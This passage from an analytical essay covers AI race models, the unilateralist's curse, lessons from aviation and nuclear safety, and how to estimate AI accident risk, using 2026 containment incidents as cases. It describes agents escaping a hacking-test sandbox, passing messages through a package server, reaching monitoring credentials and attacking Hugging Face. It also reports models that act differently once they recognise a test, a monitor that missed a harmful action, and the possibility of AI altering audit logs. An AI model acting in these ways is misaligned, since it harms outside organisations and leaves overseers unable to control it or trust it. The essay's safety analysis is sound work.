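| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
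| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. Less obviously, knowledge of the teams' abilities can too. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's ability is public, the strongest team can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but it will cut corners if a rival is close behind.

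One exception is that when enmity is low and ability counts for little, the race is sometimes safer if teams know everyone's ability than if they know only their own. Another is that more teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

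The most questionable part of the model is the subtraction in c − s, which assumes that every increase in safety slows a team down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same assumption when it states that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is faster and easier without regard for safety. Some precautions do slow development. Testing takes weeks, and safety researchers need computers that others could use to train a stronger model.

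But accidents also cause delays. The pauses of 2026 held up work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and better sandboxes might well have been faster overall. Safety and speed conflict most when a precaution guards against a rare accident, because a company that skips the precaution will usually avoid the accident anyway.

### Can competitors slow down together?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even when each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part,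 so it may as well try to win.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe is the same for every competitor, so it doesn't affect any competitor's choice between waiting and deploying, even if the disaster would be ten times worse.

That conclusion assumes that one competitor's restraint doesn't reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that it can, and they get a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research.

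A firm's profits grow with its own progress at rate α and shrink with its rival's progress at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If racing brings disaster at a lower rate than this, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the rate of disaster is higher than this second limit, endless racing by both is not stable, because even a firm facing a determined racer would rather slow down for a while. Between the two limits, the firms may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

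*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models an AI race as a game. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, and an unsafe player has less than about a 52 percent chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is that everyone is unsafe. Between about 52 and 92 percent, everyone being safe is also stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that racing is always in a competitor's interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

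For accidents inside a company, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems better. If OpenAI had not run its hacking test, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week, and no competitor's agents would have done so instead. The argument that someone else will do it anyway is much stronger when applied to building powerful AI than to leaving a route out of a sandbox.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on how rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so openness about what their models can do probably helps more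 than the older model suggests.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of moving from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, three competing companies make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A competing company accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much risk as the companies would require if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership.

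The common rule in Gan's model is based only on the companies' interests, and leaves out both the public's losses in a catastrophe and consumers' gains from AI. So competition can push companies to take more risk than they would choose as a group, even without counting the harm to outsiders.

One company acting alone achieves little here. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Spending more on safety helps less than it otherwise would, because the companies respond by racing faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about acting alone, and find that a credible commitment by one company should slow its competitors.

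Gan's figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research, which largely guarantees that competition will look important. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, competition explains less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The common rule still reduces the risk sharply, to about 4 percent.

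### When well-meaning people disagree

A company that cared about everyone equally and had no wish to beat its rivals could still take too much risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how. Suppose several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take an action that would affect everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action happens if even one estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

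One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 because he believed a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(z) is the chance that an error is below z, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten, even if nobody in the group is reckless or unusually optimistic by temperament.

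AI development fits this pattern fairly well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that prominent researchers disagree sharply about how risky AGI would be. If the heads of several companies disagree that much about a dangerous experiment, the one who thinks it is safe will run it.

People can avoid the unilateralist's curse without cooperating if each considers what being the only one in favor would imply, and requires a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects even those who allow for it. People can also share their evidence, or hold a vote and accept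 the result. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped some genetic engineering research until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at a conference the next year.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side, arguing that much progress has come from people who did what most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule of deferring to the majority might have done harm in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. But they suggest that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures.

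The calculation also assumes that people make independent errors, which is doubtful for AI companies because they hire each other's staff, use similar methods and read the same research. Four companies may hold fewer than four independent opinions, which weakens the curse. A vote among the companies would also help less, because it would not correct a mistake they all share. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry that a vote could leave out people who never developed the means to take an action because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would include few people who consider frontier AI too dangerous to build, since they seldom end up running a company that builds it.

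### Asking the people at risk

The arguments so far add up gains and losses. Another argument is that people have a right to a say in the risks others impose on them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could take some action, and two of them favor it. Millions of others would be affected, and almost all of them think it would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues write that it might seem morally better to let everyone affected vote, but they leave the question open.

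This argument can apply even when a project is good overall. If outsiders gain $9 billion in the earlier example, the benefits exceed the expected harm. But the gains may go to customers and shareholders, while people who have never used the product bear part of the risk. A positive total doesn't explain why the company is entitled to risk those people's safety. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to anything when OpenAI started its hacking test.

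A right to be asked, taken literally, would let anyone veto any risk and make ordinary life impossible. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at risk every day without their permission. Bostrom and colleagues also note that vetoes create their own curse, in which the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. They use an example from Norse mythology, in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused.

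A requirement that people have some say or protection is more plausible than a requirement that each of them consent to every risk. Pedestrians never agreed to any particular car journey, but they can vote for the governments that set speed limits, and drivers usually have to carry insurance. People who face a risk from AI development could likewise have a say in the rules, or at least some protection and compensation. A company cannot provide all of this by being more careful in private. Even if it counted every outsider's losses correctly, it would still be deciding for them how much risk they should bear.

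## What can AI companies learn from other hazardous industries?

Selfish incentives don't explain every accident. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, and the staff who let the hacking test continue on June 27 were presumably trying to do their jobs. Researchers have spent decades studying similar cases in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, in which capable people at well-funded organizations missed or accepted warning signs. They disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable and where to look for the cause.

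### Accidents nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where several minor faults combined in a way that the operators could not make sense of at the time. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so fast that people have little time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled.

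OpenAI's research network was more complex than it looked, because the package server connected agents that the company meant to keep apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, a model in one test run found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login. In that day's break-in at OpenAI, agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors, which few people planning a hacking test would have thought to check that it could reach.

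Safety equipment adds complexity, so it can sometimes make an accident worse. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply several accident theories to AI. They cite Three Mile Island, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges left the operators more confused. They have a similar worry about software that explains an AI system's mistakes, since a misleading explanation can be worse than a bare error message.

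Perrow thought people should give up the most dangerous of these technologies, including nuclear power. A milder response is to loosen the coupling. OpenAI has removed the shared login from new research work and is building tools to halt every test of a given type at once.

The July attack was probably not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, though. The agents' teamwork was a surprise, but a shared login on a server that could reach the internet is an ordinary security weakness. Staff also had weeks to act on what they had seen.

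### Organizations with few accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, that had few accidents although Perrow's theory implied they would have many. Perrow had argued that a complex, tightly coupled system needs local and central control at once, and that no organization can provide both. These "high reliability organizations" seemed to provide both. People on the spot made the decisions, but they shared goals and habits that the organization set centrally. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing.

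Williams and Yampolskiy list other traits that the organizational theorist Karl Weick found in such organizations. These organizations make safety a strategic priority, keep backups, train constantly, and encourage everyone to watch for trouble. Safety culture roughly means shared habits of this kind. The term spread after international experts used it to explain the Chernobyl disaster.

Weick's organizations also do only limited learning by trial and error, and AI companies differ from them most in this respect. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants,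 so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems and improving its monitoring.

Trial and error is a sensible way to improve a chatbot when the company can undo its mistakes within days, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it is a much worse way to learn how to contain an agent that can break into other companies.

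But the research on reliable organizations has limits. Much of it looked for traits that successful organizations share, and organizations that later had disasters may have had many of the same traits. Also, an aircraft carrier's crew works with much the same aircraft for years, while a frontier AI developer replaces its most hazardous equipment every few months, before its staff know it well.

Reliability can also fade. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile Perrow and Weick by looking at how organizations change over time. The attempt uses the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safety measure is a slice with moving holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. An organization may start with good procedures, but staff gradually adapt them to work faster, and a good safety record makes this seem harmless. Scott Snook called this gradual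 change "practical drift" after studying a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

### When warnings become ordinary

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had been finding damaged seals after flights for years. The design did not allow for any damage, but each time they analyzed it, they concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage and flew it again. Each safe flight made further damage easier to accept. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved mostly followed the rules and did not think they were taking an unusual risk.

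If the same thing happened at OpenAI, staff must have seen something unexpected, judged it acceptable, and then treated that judgment as a reason to tolerate the next warning.

The June 27 decision fits this best, because the responders knew that agents were misusing the package server and still saw no need to stop the test. There is also some evidence that such events were familiar. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time magazine that the attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. They suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off access. If so, OpenAI had another sign that its agents were communicating.

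But the evidence for normalization is incomplete. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board when they handled the repairs in early July, so they cannot have grown used to it. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the on-call staff in June relied on what another team had seen in May. The remark in Time comes from one unnamed person and refers to unspecified incidents, which could have been break-outs or just agents looking up answers online.

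A failure to pass on information better explains the restart on July 7. Vaughan's account of Challenger also covers this problem, which she calls "structural secrecy". Dividing work among teams can keep each of them from seeing the whole danger.

Vaughan also wrote about pressure to keep to a schedule, and there are signs of that at OpenAI. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives with concerns about the monitoring of new models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The executives seem to have heard the warning and overruled it, which is different from no longer noticing it.

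In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alarm of June 27 had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the test, because the alarm was real. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to wait felt that they had to prove that flying was unsafe.

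### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen when every part works as specified, so she objects to looking for the part that failed. The Mars Polar Lander's sensors and software both met their specifications, but the lander probably crashed in 1999 because the software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown and switched off the engines too early.

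In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. An analyst first identifies what must never happen, then asks who or what at each level should prevent it. Anyone in control needs a way to act, feedback, and an accurate picture of what is going on. Control can fail because someone doesn't act, does the wrong thing, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon.

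Suppose the rule is that agents in a hacking test must never reach outside systems. A rough analysis of the July attack might look like this:

| Level | What it should have ensured | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Agents stay within their tasks | Some agents earned reward for probing other systems |
| Package server | Agents can install software and do nothing else | Agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet |
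| On-call staff | Someone stops a test that gets out of bounds | They advised that there was no need to stop |
| Incident leaders | Tests restart only once the agents are contained | They did not know about the message board |
| Executives | Staff have the time and tools to monitor tests | They told worried employees that tests had to move fast |

The agents were persistent, as OpenAI had trained them to be, so they are the hardest part of this system to describe as broken. Someone looking only for a faulty component would have found the flaw in the server, fixed it and restarted the tests, which is more or less what OpenAI did in early July.

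However, a missing control at every level is easy to find after an accident. Leveson's method is more useful if it reveals the gaps beforehand, but an analyst in April might not have thought that agents could leave each other notes on a package server.

### Confidential reports of near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic control clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

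The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, exists to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and phone number on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the account and may call with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it as proof of the report. They remove identifying details before adding the account to a public database, and send an alert if the hazard is urgent.

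People who report also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the person reported the event within 10 days and did not break the rule on purpose. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and anyone with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA gives up some penalties but learns about hazards that people would otherwise keep quiet about.

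With a similar reporting system for AI, the OpenAI team that saw the message board could have reported it in May. Other developers could then have checked their own package servers, and OpenAI's incident leaders might have read the alert themselves. No such system was in place. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, noted after the attack that no law in force required AI companies to tell the public about containment failures. At that point only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any, though Meta did so later.

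Reports would be harder to keep confidential in AI than in aviation. There are thousands of airline crews but only a few frontier developers, so a report without names may still reveal the company. It may also contain trade secrets. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three employees fired in 2026 say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, disputes like this will make staff hesitate to report problems unless they know exactly what they may report and to whom.

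### Investigators the company does not choose

Near-miss reports are good for finding common hazards, but somebody still has to work out why a serious accident happened. In US aviation this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

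After a major crash, the board sends a team to take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The board can compel people to testify and hand over records. The airline, the aircraft's maker and the unions usually take part because they know the equipment, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and they do not write the conclusions. The board publishes the evidence it relied on and votes on the cause.

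The board is independent of the regulator as well as the airline. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly so that it could criticize the department's work. It cannot fine anyone or order changes, and the FAA decides whether to follow its recommendations. Courts cannot use its conclusions in lawsuits over damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. The NTSB (2025) asked for 445 full-time staff and $145 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a tiny sum by the standards of AI companies.

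METR proposed outside investigations of AI incidents on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

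In an investigation of this kind, researchers would ask what the agent did, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then trace the behavior to particular training runs and ask whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones so the public gets the basic facts sooner.

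METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in August was much narrower than this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report praised the investigators but said that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation unless it gives a neutral body the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it can investigate a company only if that company gives it access.

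In a proposal quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI call on Congress to create a federal body that could compel evidence and bring in outside experts such as METR. They would limit investigations to the incident, open them only after clear triggers, and protect some confidential information by law. That protection matters because a full account of how agents broke into a company could help criminals do the same. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep investigators out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out in *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

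### Where the comparison is weakest

Aircraft investigators can examine a cracked wing and say why it broke, but AI researchers have no settled theory of why models misbehave. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone doesn't establish that a model has bad aims, and that researchers who investigated worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic, however, revised its account of its own incidents from a fairly innocent explanation to a worse one.

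But aviation also started without a complete theory. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until it cracked, which taught engineers a great deal about metal fatigue. AI researchers can do something similar more cheaply by replaying an incident with fresh copies of the model. Researchers also don't need a theory of AI to understand many causes of the July attack, such as the shared login and the alarm that did not stop the test.

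A more serious difference is that an AI agent can search for a way past a barrier, so the holes in the Swiss cheese no longer have to line up by chance. Suppose three barriers each let a random fault through 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, a fault gets past all three one time in a million. But suppose an agent can try each barrier 500 times, with an independent 1 percent chance on each try, and keeps whatever access it gains. It will get past any one barrier with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 percent, and past all three about 98 percent of the time.

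Nuclear plants and airports have experience with intelligent opponents, since they guard against saboteurs and hijackers. OpenAI similarly based the new design for its research network on the assumption that any single part may be compromised. But an AI company may run thousands of AI systems that could sabotage it from inside, a threat that nuclear plants do not normally face on that scale. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system could also alter the records used to investigate it. METR has warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehavior, and wants companies to protect their logging tools as critical security equipment. For this problem, AI companies probably have more to learn from computer security than from aviation.

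Critics of the comparison can also say that an airliner has one purpose, while people use the same AI model for countless purposes, so nobody can list all the ways it might fail. This is a good point about public release, but it matters less for a company's own tests, where the company chooses the task, the tools and the network. Using many copies of one model also has an advantage, because a company can withdraw them all after one accident, much as regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes.

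The older industries also learned from many deaths, and often because regulators forced them to. AI companies have experienced less of both, and if the worst AI accidents are as bad as some people fear, learning from even a few would be intolerable. Three Mile Island is a more encouraging case, because the accident caused no immediate deaths, yet within the year US nuclear operators had set up a common institute to inspect one another's plants. They were still under pressure, since they feared tighter regulation and knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

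Courts can supply some of this pressure before an industry changes its habits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recounts a 1932 US case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court held that going without one fell short of reasonable care, even though carrying a radio was not yet standard practice. So if an AI company skips a cheap, well-known precaution from another industry, the fact that its competitors skip it too may be a poor defense.

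## How can the risk of an AI accident be estimated?

A company can compare a precaution's cost with its benefit only if it has some idea of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Safety engineers in other industries identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and compare the result with a limit they set beforehand. AI companies can try this too, but they have few accidents to count and replace their models every few months, so the probabilities are hard to estimate.

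### Finding hazards

The traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list a system's parts, the ways each part could fail, and what would happen if it did. They often score each failure for how bad it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, and deal with the highest scores first. For a hacking test, the list might include a firewall that lets traffic through and a monitor that crashes overnight.

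Asking how each part could fail works well for parts that break, but less well when every part works as intended. An engineer who asked how OpenAI's package server could fail might never have thought of agents using it as a message board.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's view of safety as a control problem, starts from the harm and works backward. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a hypothetical agent that helps a company's researchers run experiments on secret code and can also browse the web.

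The analyst first lists the losses the company wants to avoid, such as a leak of its code, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the agent sending data to outsiders. The analyst then maps who controls what, including the orders each person or program can give and the feedback each receives. Next, the analyst checks every order against Leveson's list of the ways control can fail, such as an order that comes too late. Finally, the analyst works out why people or software might make each of these mistakes.

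Mylius's map includes an order to shut the agent down. In one scenario, staff catch the agent trying to smuggle out code but delay the shutdown because the company is rushing to finish important research. They believe closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and whoever makes the decision underestimates the damage a leak would do. Failure mode analysis could easily miss this scenario because nothing in the system has broken.

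The scenario resembles OpenAI's decision a year later, on June 27, 2026, to let its hacking test run, though OpenAI has not said that anyone was in a hurry that day.

Mylius answers the usual complaint that STPA takes too long by citing a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months on it part-time, looking for threats to the reliability of Google's services. They concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Hindsight may have made them overconfident, but even one major incident would probably cost Google more than the two engineers did. Mylius also found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but did not describe any systematic method.

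STPA does not produce a probability, however. A company that has done it knows that a late shutdown is possible, but not whether to expect one every year or every century.

### Combining probabilities

Engineers often estimate the probability of an accident by drawing a fault tree, with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. If two events must both happen, and they are independent, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If either event is enough and both are unlikely, they can add the probabilities to get an approximate answer.

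Suppose an agent can reach an outside network only if it escapes its sandbox and a monitor then fails to cut the connection. If each barrier fails once in 100 tests and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 tests (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a stolen administrator login. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of tests. The other failures are independent, and they coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of tests. The total is 0.001081, or about one test in 925, which makes the accident almost 11 times as likely as it would be if all the failures were independent.

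A third barrier barely helps if the same login disables it too. The chance that all three fail falls only to about one in 1,000, compared with one in a million if they were independent. The company would do better to remove the shared login.

AI safeguards can also share causes of failure that are hard to see on a diagram. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its hacking incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and this bad argument undermined both its own restraint and the monitoring meant to back it up. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this sort of behavior reliably, which is a good reason to use safeguards that work in different ways.

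Probabilistic risk assessment applies this reasoning to a whole system. In a nuclear plant, for example, analysts estimate how often each kind of trouble starts, trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails, and add up the chances of the sequences that end with damage to the reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this is harder for AI. Engineers know or can model the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. Retraining also changes how a model behaves, and the model may fail in ways that nobody has mapped. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

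In their version, assessors look for hazards in a model's abilities, its knowledge, its tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one of these at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the model's dangerous skills as well as from its mistakes. Then they trace a path from each hazard to the final harm and put the likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of choosing exact figures. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

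Broad ranges avoid the false precision of decimals, but the uncertainty grows quickly as the steps leading to an accident are multiplied together. Suppose an accident takes three steps, and each has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000, so a company could call the same activity very safe or rather dangerous, consistently with these ranges. The written assumptions are probably more useful than the final figure, because a critic can see which step the answer depends on and dispute it.

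### Counting past incidents

A company could also count incidents instead of drawing diagrams. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three hacking incidents in 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 2 per 100,000. With so few incidents, the true rate could easily be different. If the average number of incidents expected in that many runs were 0.62, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or more, and if it were 8.8, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer. Dividing 0.62 and 8.8 by 141,006 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

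This measurement is a poor guide to the next model because the calculation assumes that every run had the same, independent chance of an incident. In all three incidents, the same misunderstanding with one outside firm had left the internet open. If, as a hypothetical example, only 2,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate was 150 per 100,000 in those runs and zero in the rest. Fixing the misunderstanding would remove most of the risk that the count measured, but a new mistake of the same kind could cause many incidents at once.

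The rate also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic counted three because the models had broken into three organizations, but the break-ins happened in six runs, four of them against the same company. Counting runs doubles the rate to about 4 per 100,000. Including milder unintended actions, like those Anthropic described in October, would raise the count further.

The number of runs in the calculation matters just as much. After its wider search, Anthropic had found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, compared with one in 47,000 in July. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and not because its models had become 2,500 times safer.

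An average over older models also doesn't show what the next one will do, because models can behave very differently in the same situation. A different model caused each of the three incidents. Anthropic later built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent.

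A record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a company has had no incidents in n comparable runs, it can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that agents escape their sandbox in fewer than one run in a million, it would need about three million runs without an escape, all with a model and sandbox like the ones it plans to use, and it would probably have a new model before it finished them.

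### Models that recognize tests

More test runs help only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers increasingly struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it. They also point out that testing can set only a lower limit on a model's abilities, because the model may have abilities that testers fail to bring out.

A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks when it recognizes a test, and once in 100 when it takes the task to be real. A million recognizable tests would measure the first rate very accurately but provide no information about the second.

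The error can also go the other way. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. On a real network they might be more careful, or they might wrongly decide that it is a simulation too, as Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote during its incident. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, which seems right. It also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so asking a model about its own behavior isn't a reliable alternative.

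Testers can make their exercises more realistic, but one way to do that in hacking tests is to connect the model to the real internet, which is the hazard a sandbox is meant to prevent.

### The Compton constant

The most ambitious proposal is to calculate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI altogether. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this probability the Compton constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Their co-author Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies trying to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect) to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told reporters, according to PC Gamer. He also hopes that a standard calculation shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety.

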